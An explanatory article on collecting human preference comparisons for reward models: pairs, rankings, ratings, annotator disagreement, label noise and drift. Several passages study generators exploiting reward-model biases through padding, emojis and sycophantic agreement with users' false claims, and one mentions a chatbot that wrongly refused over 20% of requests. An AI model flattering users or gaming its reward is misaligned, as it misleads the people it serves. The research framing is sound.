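The simplest way to get a pair of outputs is to sample the current generator twice. This also produces the kind of outputs that the reward model will have to score in training. But two samples from one model can be so similar that neither is clearly better, a problem Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019.

A reward model learns little from pairs of answers that are too similar, because their labels are nearly random. If the model gives both answers the same score, a vote for A pushes A's score up by 0.5 units and a vote for B pushes it down by 0.5. When the answers are equally good, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise.

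Pairs of very different outputs have reliable labels, but the reward model soon learns little from them. Once it scores a fluent answer 4 points above a garbled one, it gives the garbled answer only a 1.8% chance of being preferred, and the gradient on the score difference is 28 times smaller than it was at equal scores. Such a pair also doesn't show which difference mattered. If the winner is more accurate, longer and friendlier, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any of these features.

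Meta tried to make the two responses in each pair usefully different by drawing them from two versions of its chat model and varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. As the models improved, annotators still found more and more pairs nearly equal. The finished helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

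For Llama 3, Meta again used two models per prompt, sometimes with different training data or strengths, such as coding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained only on pairs in which the winner was marked "better" or "significantly better", not "slightly" or "marginally" better. This removes many unreliable labels, but it may leave the reward model less able to rank the outputs of a good generator, which often differ only slightly.

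Developers can also deliberately create differences between outputs. After choosing an answer, Llama 3's annotators could edit it or ask the model to improve it. This produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last. Nie and colleagues used rewriting prompts designed by experts to generate some alternatives. A careful edit changes few things at once, so it is clearer what the reward model should learn.

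Developers can make some pairs without a human judge. For instance, they can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask for the same poem without that condition. For the prompt with the condition, the first poem becomes the preferred answer and the second becomes the rejected one. But in the textbook's example, the second poem was also worse as a poem, so the two differed in more than whether they met the condition.

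### Choosing between two answers

For Llama 2, Meta asked annotators to choose between two answers, mainly because this format allowed the greatest variety of prompts. An answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as instructions for making a bomb, so Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, with different guidelines for what counts as better. It removed every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

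Many developers also ask annotators how strongly they prefer the output they chose. The scale usually allows a tie at its midpoint if it has an odd number of points, and otherwise forces a choice. Anthropic's early scale had eight points, but its researchers ignored the strength of the preference when training the reward model.

*Llama 2* made use of the strength by subtracting a margin $m$ from the difference in scores:

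$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.37. With a margin of 1, the loss is the same as if the preferred answer were 0.2 points behind, which is 0.80. With a margin of 3, it is 2.31. The reward model therefore has to separate the answers more widely when the annotator had a strong preference. Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness data:

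| Annotator's preference | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

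The gain from the margin was about half a point on average. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which *Llama 2* warns could affect PPO. Meta dropped it for Llama 3, and Lambert attributes this to diminishing improvements at scale.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by the strength instead:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

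A pair with strength 3 then has the same effect as three copies of a pair with strength 1, and the reward model doesn't have to reach any particular gap between scores. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 92.7 on RewardBench with this loss, and 91.5 with either the plain loss or a margin. The gain is modest and comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that weighting comparisons by strength can be useful.

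### Ranking four to nine outputs

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by showing labellers between four and nine answers at once and asking for a ranking. With $K$ answers, there are $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs:

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Possible rankings | Most information in one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 9.5 bits |
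| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 12.3 bits |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | 15.3 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

The last column shows that 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 separate judgements, which could provide up to 36 bits. This is because a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has already implied a preference for A over C. The figures assume no ties, and a ranking carries this much information only if every order is equally likely beforehand.

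Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same answer could contribute to eight separate weight updates in a single pass through the data, and the reward model overfitted. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that the pairs contributed to a single update. This considerably improved accuracy on new comparisons.

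Keeping the pairs together also saved computation. The reward model scores each of the nine answers once, and those nine scores are enough to compare all 36 pairs. Processing the pairs separately would require 72 scores. Ouyang and colleagues also averaged the loss over the pairs for each prompt. Without averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

### The Plackett–Luce model

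A developer can also train on the ranking directly, without splitting it into pairs. The usual formula is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives the general form, which for three answers is

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}.$$

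With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. As in that model, adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.6 for C. Their exponentials are 3.32, 1.49 and 0.55, which add up to 5.36. The chance that A comes first is 3.32/5.36, or 62%. The chance that B then beats C is 1.49/(1.49 + 0.55), or 73%. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.62 × 0.73, or about 45%, and the loss is $-\log 0.453$, or 0.79.

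If the developer splits the ranking into pairs, the reward model predicts A over B with 69% probability, A over C with 86% and B over C with 73%. The three losses are 0.37, 0.15 and 0.31, which add up to 0.84. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 43%, slightly less than under Plackett–Luce, because three independent choices could also contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. That circle and its reverse have a combined probability of 14%, but neither can occur in a ranking.

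The two methods would change the scores in much the same way. The table shows how strongly this one ranking pushes each score up or down, before averaging over pairs.

| Answer | Plackett–Luce | Sum over three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.38 | +0.45 |
| B | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| C | −0.37 | −0.41 |

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that fitting the whole ranking and splitting it into pairs both find the right reward with enough data, if people choose according to the Plackett–Luce model and the reward is a linear function of known features. With large amounts of data, fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates.

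*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reviews work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed that longer rankings can in theory reduce the amount of data needed, but that a method that split them into pairs was faster and gave better results in practice. The review also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett–Luce is less fragile than Bradley–Terry when people almost always make the same choice. Lambert reports that Plackett–Luce has had some use in practice, including in the reward models for the Starling chatbots.

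Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers only to pick the best of four outputs. The probability of that choice is the first factor in the Plackett–Luce formula, with four terms in the denominator. The choice shows that the winner beat the other three, but not how those three compare.

### Rating each output separately

An annotator can also give each answer a score, for example from 1 to 5. The developer has to convert these scores into pairs to use them with the Bradley–Terry loss. If four answers to a prompt receive 5, 4, 4 and 2, five of the six possible pairs have a winner, and the two answers rated 4 tie. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, takes only one pair from each prompt, matching the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

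This conversion discards differences that people can see. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA had annotators rate the helpfulness of two answers separately on a five-point scale and then compare them directly. The difference in ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the direct comparison, but when two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, reward models trained on pairs derived from ratings did relatively poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that people use different standards when they rate answers individually than when they compare them.

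A reward model trained to predict helpfulness ratings, without any pairs, scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues then trained this model on the direct comparisons, with the loss multiplied by strength of preference, and reached 93.7. Training on the comparisons alone with the same loss had given 92.7. Developers who have ratings may therefore get better results by training a model to predict them than by converting them into pairs.

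Ties are a problem for direct comparisons too, because the Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team gave its annotators no option for equally good answers, so that they would look for small differences. Averaging the annotators' choices still produced ties when they disagreed. For example, the average of −1, −1 and 1 rounds to zero. The team excluded these ties, 22% of its comparisons, from training.

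Excluding ties can remove useful evidence. If people find a long answer and a short one equally good, the reward model should learn that the extra length doesn't matter. When the developer drops such pairs, the model trains only on pairs in which people preferred one answer. If the preferred answers happen to be longer, the training data has fewer counterexamples to the idea that longer answers are better.

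Ratings from different people are also hard to compare. Suppose a strict annotator gives two answers 2 and 3, and a lenient one gives two others 4 and 5. A reward model trained on these numbers would learn that both of the lenient annotator's answers are better than both of the strict annotator's, which may be wrong. Asking each person which of two answers is better avoids this, because the person's strictness applies to both. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public website for comparing chatbots, gives a similar reason for collecting votes between pairs: it is hard to get many people to follow one grading standard.

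Asking for the strength of a preference partly brings the problem back. In the HelpSteer3 data, one company's annotators judged the general, scientific and coding prompts, and their ratings clustered around "better". Another company's annotators judged the prompts in other languages, and their combined preferences clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues think the companies may have trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, making the responses more alike. If the annotators' training did differ, a margin or weight based on preference strength would treat that difference as a difference in response quality.

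### Finished conversations and live ones

A chatbot's answer often depends on earlier turns in the conversation. Annotators can read a finished conversation and judge only the last answer, or chat with the model and choose between two answers at each turn. Nie and colleagues call these static and interactive annotation.

In static annotation, the developer can use real users' conversations and have several people judge the same answers. The HelpSteer3 team did this, but many of the conversations contained ChatGPT answers, which the team didn't want in its data. It replaced every chatbot answer before the last with one from its own pool of models, then asked annotators to compare two new final answers. Users had written their follow-up questions in reply to the original answers, so some of the questions may not fit the replacements.

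Live annotation avoids this mismatch because the annotator responds to what the model has just written. The Llama 3 team had annotators compare answers at every turn, then split each conversation into one example per turn. A four-turn conversation gives four comparisons, and the prompt for the last includes the three earlier turns. These examples overlap heavily, much like pairs from one ranking, so a developer has to keep long conversations from dominating the data.

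A live conversation normally continues with the answer the annotator chose. This keeps the conversation going well, but the earlier answers in the data are then mostly winning ones, so the reward model gets little training in judging how well a generator recovers from a bad answer. When Nie and colleagues used live conversations to compare two generators, they continued with one of the two answers at random so that the history would not favour either generator.

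Nie and colleagues also found live choices harder to predict. Their last reward model agreed with annotators on 74.6% of static comparisons and 65.0% of live ones, a difference they attribute to the changing nature of live conversations. Participants may also choose according to where they want the conversation to go, which the text may not reveal. Live comparisons could still be just as useful for training, since a chatbot's users also take part in the conversation.

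### Choices made by users

Products can also collect comparisons from ordinary users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces one such request with nearly identical answers, so the choice would have been of little use for training a reward model. Midjourney and most other popular image generators show several images for each prompt, and their developers use the user's selection as training data.

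Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website write any prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for one, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they have a preference. *Chatbot Arena* describes the votes as a way to evaluate models, but they have the same form as the comparisons used to train reward models.

Unlike paid labellers, users know what they wanted, but nobody selects them to represent a population or requires them to answer. People who visit a website to compare chatbots are probably more interested in AI than most users, and some of their prompts will be tests rather than things they need. Visitors who can't decide may leave without voting, so close pairs may be missing from the data. Showing two answers to randomly selected users of a product avoids the problem of unrepresentative visitors, but the data still comes only from those who respond,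 and some of them may click on either answer just to continue.

The product also affects which prompts people send. Ouyang and colleagues say their prompts came from people using InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage in their tests. ShareGPT, one of the sources for HelpSteer3, contains conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that its prompts in languages other than English may be relatively simple because users at the time expected little of the chatbot in those languages. A reward model trained on such prompts has fewer examples of the harder requests that people make once a product improves.

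### Filters on length and emoji count

Before training its preference models for AI characters, Meta filtered the pairs by how much the two answers differed in length and number of emojis, to stop the reward model from relying on superficial features that often accompany a good answer. Nie and colleagues don't give the limits they used. If most winners in the data are much longer than the losers, a reward model can predict many choices correctly from length alone, which it can't do when the two answers are about equally long.

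The filter also removes some useful comparisons, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as including a step that the other one left out. It also can't remove a preference for small differences. If the winner usually has one more emoji than the loser, the reward model could still learn to favour emojis even if every pair passes the filter. Nie and colleagues therefore also compared how often features such as emojis, formatting and stock phrases like "I feel like" appeared in preferred and rejected answers overall.

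These measures did not fully control the generator's style. Emoji use rose sharply in the model's eleventh and twelfth versions, and the team had to change its annotation guidelines and data mix to reduce it. In a separate experiment, they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the generator's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that the generator was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so they began to clean the prompts as well.

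## How reliable are the comparisons, and how fast do they go out of date?

Two people who compare the same answers often choose differently. The labellers who ranked answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group that OpenAI hired to check the results agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

Recent figures are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by language models. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so many of the choices were probably close.

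Some developers report much higher agreement because they measure it after removing some of the disagreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, after dropping outlying ratings and the pairs with the widest disagreement. Similar filtering gave 0.88 for the older HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept every HelpSteer2 annotation and reports 0.39. It used separate ratings of each answer rather than direct choices between answers, which may account for some of the difference.

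### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues read samples of annotator disagreements from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Length and level of detail contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of the MultiPref ones, formatting to 32% and 20%, and ambiguous prompts to 22% and 20%. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 24% and 14%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from people wanting different things rather than from carelessness.

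The usual training method hides this kind of disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on these datasets, the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed. A generator trained on such scores learns to produce the answers one group prefers, even where other people disagree.

People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and a change to "about the same" counted as a different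 choice. Even so, if individuals change their minds this often, stable differences in taste can't explain all the disagreement between people.

Clearer instructions can help annotators agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that read images as well as text, rewrote its annotation instructions after finding low agreement. The share of comparisons on which annotators did not contradict each other then rose from 63% to 75%.

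### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. If people disagree, no reward model can reach 100% accuracy on individual choices, but the limit is not the same as the rate at which two people agree.

Suppose that for every pair of answers, 83% of people prefer the same one. Two random people then agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%. A reward model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random person's choice 83% of the time, the highest rate possible. It does better than a second person would because it never picks the less popular answer.

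If everyone instead agrees on 44% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 56%, two people still agree 72% of the time (44% + 28%). The best possible accuracy is then also 72%, because random choices can't be predicted. So 72% agreement is compatible with a best possible accuracy anywhere from 72% to 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for models trained on their data, and their best model reached 65.7%. That rate is the limit only in the second case. They also tested against the majority choice of three experts, which is less noisy than one person's choice. In the first case, a perfect model would match such majorities about 92% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a language model that did beat the agreement rate. Annotators agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive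 only 56.0% of the time, but the model matched their majority choice 72.0% of the time.

Noise also makes improvements harder to see. If a share $e$ of test labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy $p$ will have a measured accuracy of

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e).$$

If 20% of labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 68% and a true accuracy of 90% as 74%, so a ten-point improvement appears as six points.

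### Meta's three-annotator experiment

Nie and colleagues tested how disagreement between annotators affects both training and evaluation. They took pairs of answers from the traffic of Meta's AI characters and had three annotators judge each pair independently. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, all three judgements of every pair, and one randomly chosen judgement per pair.

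Each model was tested on random single judgements and on unanimous ones. The pointwise models in the table score each answer separately, as a normal reward model does. The pairwise models read both answers together and choose one.

| Training data | Pointwise, single labels | Pointwise, unanimous labels | Pairwise, single labels | Pairwise, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these annotations | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
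| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random judgement | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training raised the pointwise model's accuracy only slightly on single labels, from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, but raised it from 66.8% to about 71% on unanimous labels. Someone with only the single-label test might have concluded that the new data was useless.

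The quality of the training labels, by contrast, hardly mattered. Models trained on one random judgement per pair did about as well on the unanimous test as models trained only on unanimous pairs, and their data needed a third as many judgements. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect several judgements for each test pair and spend the rest on single judgements of many training pairs. Nie and colleagues caution that they measured how engaging an answer was, which is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in training too.

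Testing only on pairs where all three raters agreed leaves out the closest pairs, so 71% overstates how well the reward model would rank two similar answers. The test also still contains some noise, because three people choosing at random between two answers will all agree one time in four.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate noisy labels because random errors push scores in both directions and largely cancel out. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with arbitrary ones, some of which would have been right by luck, a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

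However, noisy labels can harm a reward model without lowering its accuracy, because noise shrinks the gaps between scores before it changes their order. Suppose 95% of people prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry loss then leads to a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If 15% of the labels are reversed at random, only 81.5% of them favour A, and the gap falls by about half, to 1.48. Accuracy is unchanged because A still scores higher, but smaller gaps mean lower reward variance, which slows the generator's training.

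Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, observed this pattern by reversing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its average score gap had halved when 16% were reversed. For a larger reward model, built from Gemma 2 2B, the gap halved at 33%.

Human errors are probably more harmful than these random reversals because people are least consistent on close pairs, as the participants who repeated their judgements showed. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Most of the signal survived when the reversed pairs had the largest score gaps, but almost none did when they had the smallest. Some public datasets may also be very noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates that range from minor noise to almost 50%, the point at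 which labels carry no information.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Biases that raters share don't cancel out. If most labellers slightly favour longer answers, collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model more consistent in scoring longer answers higher.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that labellers as a group prefer long answers, even though individuals often disagree about length. The effect on a reward model can be modest. Wu found a correlation of 0.16 between length and score for the small reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores. A generator can still exploit this bias by padding its answers.

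The raters may not be the only source of the bias. When Wu reversed half the labels, which left no information in them, the correlation with length rose to 0.39. That preference for length must have come from the network or its training. Clear labels seem to limit this tendency, so reducing label noise may also reduce length bias.

In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with conflicting preferences tended to learn superficial patterns such as text format. If one labeller prefers brief answers and another prefers thorough ones, their choices conflict, and the most consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers may be a minor feature such as bullet points.

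A confident tone can mislead raters because checking a claim takes much longer than reading it. Another of Wu's experiments shows how easily people accept a specific, confident statement. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

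This experiment shows that a written explanation, which HelpSteer3's annotators had to provide, is weak evidence of a careful choice. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are unreliable, since ordinary annotation tools don't swap answers. It also can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of being told "you chose this".

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user, which can train a generator to be sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. Many researchers have since cited this as a reason chatbots flatter their users.

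Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker and less consistent pattern. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user's claim and to judge whether the claim was valid. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The data came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared sets of four answers.

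| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the remaining preference for agreement was appropriate because the user was right. Chatbot Arena was the clearest exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, because Arena voters pick a personal favourite, while the Community Alignment task may encourage more careful thought about values.

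Arena voters also judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this increases the bias, because a person with a mistaken belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Someone else judging the same answers may not hold that belief. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits this explanation, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

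Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models also favour sycophantic responses. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Using these scores to select responses through best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

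Their theory also shows that a majority preference for agreement doesn't always produce a higher average score for it, because a few comparisons in which people firmly reject false agreement can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the difference between the two average scores equals the average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The log-odds are 0.41 in the first nine and −3.89 in the last. Their average is −0.02, so corrections score slightly higher on average.

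### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Even reliable comparisons become less useful as the generator changes. Nie and colleagues collected four batches of comparisons for Meta's AI characters in late 2024 and, after each batch, retrained the reward model on all the data so far. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on finished conversations, then on live ones. Italics mark batches newer than the reward model's training data.

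| Last training batch | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | *57.2% / 50.3%* | *55.8% / 50.0%* | *57.5% / 51.3%* |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | *55.7% / 51.0%* | *55.5% / 52.1%* |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | *61.9% / 54.6%* |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

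On finished conversations, reward models were 72% to 75% accurate on batches they had trained on and 56% to 62% accurate on later ones. On live conversations, their accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%, little better than guessing.

The September model's accuracy had already dropped on the October batch, collected less than a month after its own, and was no lower on the December batch. If a steadily changing generator were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Nie and colleagues think each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. They don't say whether they kept the test pairs out of training. If they didn't, the models may have memorised some of the answers, which would make the table exaggerate how fast a reward model goes out of date.

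A reward model can still lose accuracy when its generator changes. For example, early versions of Meta's characters wrongly refused more than 20% of users' requests, a rate that fell below 5% by the end. A reward model trained on early comparisons can predict many choices by scoring refusals low. Once refusals are rare, most new pairs contain two cooperative answers that differ in something subtler, such as humour or how well they fit the character. The reward model has seen few comparisons decided by those differences.

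Training against the reward model makes this worse, because the generator stops producing outputs that the reward model scores low. The remaining outputs are harder to tell apart, so the reward model's errors account for more of the differences in their scores.

Repeated collection addresses this by having people judge the generator's current outputs. By December, the accuracy of Meta's reward model was similar across all four batches. New data helped mainly with its own batch. Three further rounds raised accuracy on September's finished conversations only from 72.5% to 74.2%. But the new data did little harm to performance on the old batches, and Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. If the guidelines had changed, old and new labels might have contradicted each other.

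Public datasets usually can't keep up this way. NVIDIA released the HelpSteer3 comparisons in March 2025, but the answers came from models popular in August 2024. A developer who uses them for a newer generator relies on people's judgements of answers that the generator may not give.

### Fresh prompts and old prompts

The prompts used in reinforcement learning also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained two generators from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the generator trained on newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth, which is the average amount of use among people who used the product during the test. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the product, was 1.6% higher.

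This test varied the prompts, not the comparisons, so it isn't direct evidence that a newer reward model trains a better generator. But prompts from an old version of the generator include turns that version wrote, so they train the generator to continue conversations in a style it no longer uses. This matters more with Meta's method, because it trains only the last answer and the current generator never writes the earlier turns.

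## How does a thumbs-up or a heart become a reward?

A user of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart to it. The resulting record contains the conversation, one answer and the fact that the user reacted. The Bradley–Terry loss requires two answers to the same prompt, so a developer can't use it on this record. Developers usually train the reward model as a classifier that predicts whether an answer will get the reaction.

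The network can stay the same, a copied language model with a scoring head, but the score has a new meaning. The logistic function now turns a single score $r$ into the probability of a heart. With $s = 1$ for an answer that got a heart and $s = 0$ for one that didn't, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -s \log \sigma(r) - (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big),$$

which statisticians call the cross-entropy loss. If an answer scores −2, the network predicts a heart with a probability of 12%. If the user leaves a heart, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the score up by 0.88 units. If the user doesn't, the loss is 0.13 and training pushes the score down by 0.12.

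### Predicting the prompt instead of the answer

Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores changes the cross-entropy loss but not the Bradley–Terry loss, because under cross-entropy each score stands for a definite probability. The network can therefore lower its cross-entropy loss by learning which prompts attract reactions, even if it learns nothing about which answers are good.

Suppose half of a chatbot's messages reply to users who are saying goodbye, and 0.18% of these get hearts. The other half answer tax questions, and 0.02% get hearts. A network that ignores the answers can learn to score the goodbyes 2.2 points higher. Given one random message with a heart and one without, it picks the one with the heart 70% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. But it gives every answer to the same prompt the same score, so it is useless for training a generator.

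Nie and colleagues found that, in data from Meta's AI characters, the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could do well just by recognising the task.

A preference for certain prompts does no direct harm, since it cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt, but learning about prompts may leave the network less able to learn about answers. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in eight methods that train a generator directly on comparisons. Four of the methods use the difference between two scores, and four push each score up or down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first four scored 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, and the other four scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The two groups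 did about equally well on an easy summarisation task, and results were mixed with a smaller model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses that treat each score separately waste capacity on moving all of a prompt's scores together. They did not test separate reward models, where the effect could be different.

### What a classifier can learn without pairs

In theory, a classifier can still learn to rank answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that picking the best of several answers requires only the right order, not exact probabilities. They propose training a classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the other answer. The score then reflects the answer's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. But a heart is weaker evidence than a win, because it also depends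 on whether the user bothers to react.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, connect the two losses with an inequality. For a good and a bad answer to the same prompt,

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}) < -\log \sigma(r_{\text{good}}) - \log \sigma(-r_{\text{bad}}).$$

The left side is the comparison loss, and the right side is the cross-entropy loss for the two answers. If the good answer scores 1.2 and the bad one 0.4, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.26 + 0.91, or about 1.18. Lowering the right side therefore also forces the comparison loss down. Each term on the right involves only one answer, so the developer can average over good and bad answers separately.

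This works only if the good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts. A chatbot that writes well but codes badly will collect thumbs-ups mostly for writing and thumbs-downs mostly for code. Jung and colleagues therefore train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a rating will be positive, and weight each thumbs-down by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. If 80% of the ratings for a writing prompt are positive, a thumbs-down on that prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, while a thumbs-down on a coding prompt with 20% positive ratings gets 0.25. The weighted thumbs-downs then have the same mix of prompts as the thumbs-ups.

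Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. They trained one reward model on these single answers with the cross-entropy loss and another on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model trained on single answers was 3% less accurate at picking the winners of new pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

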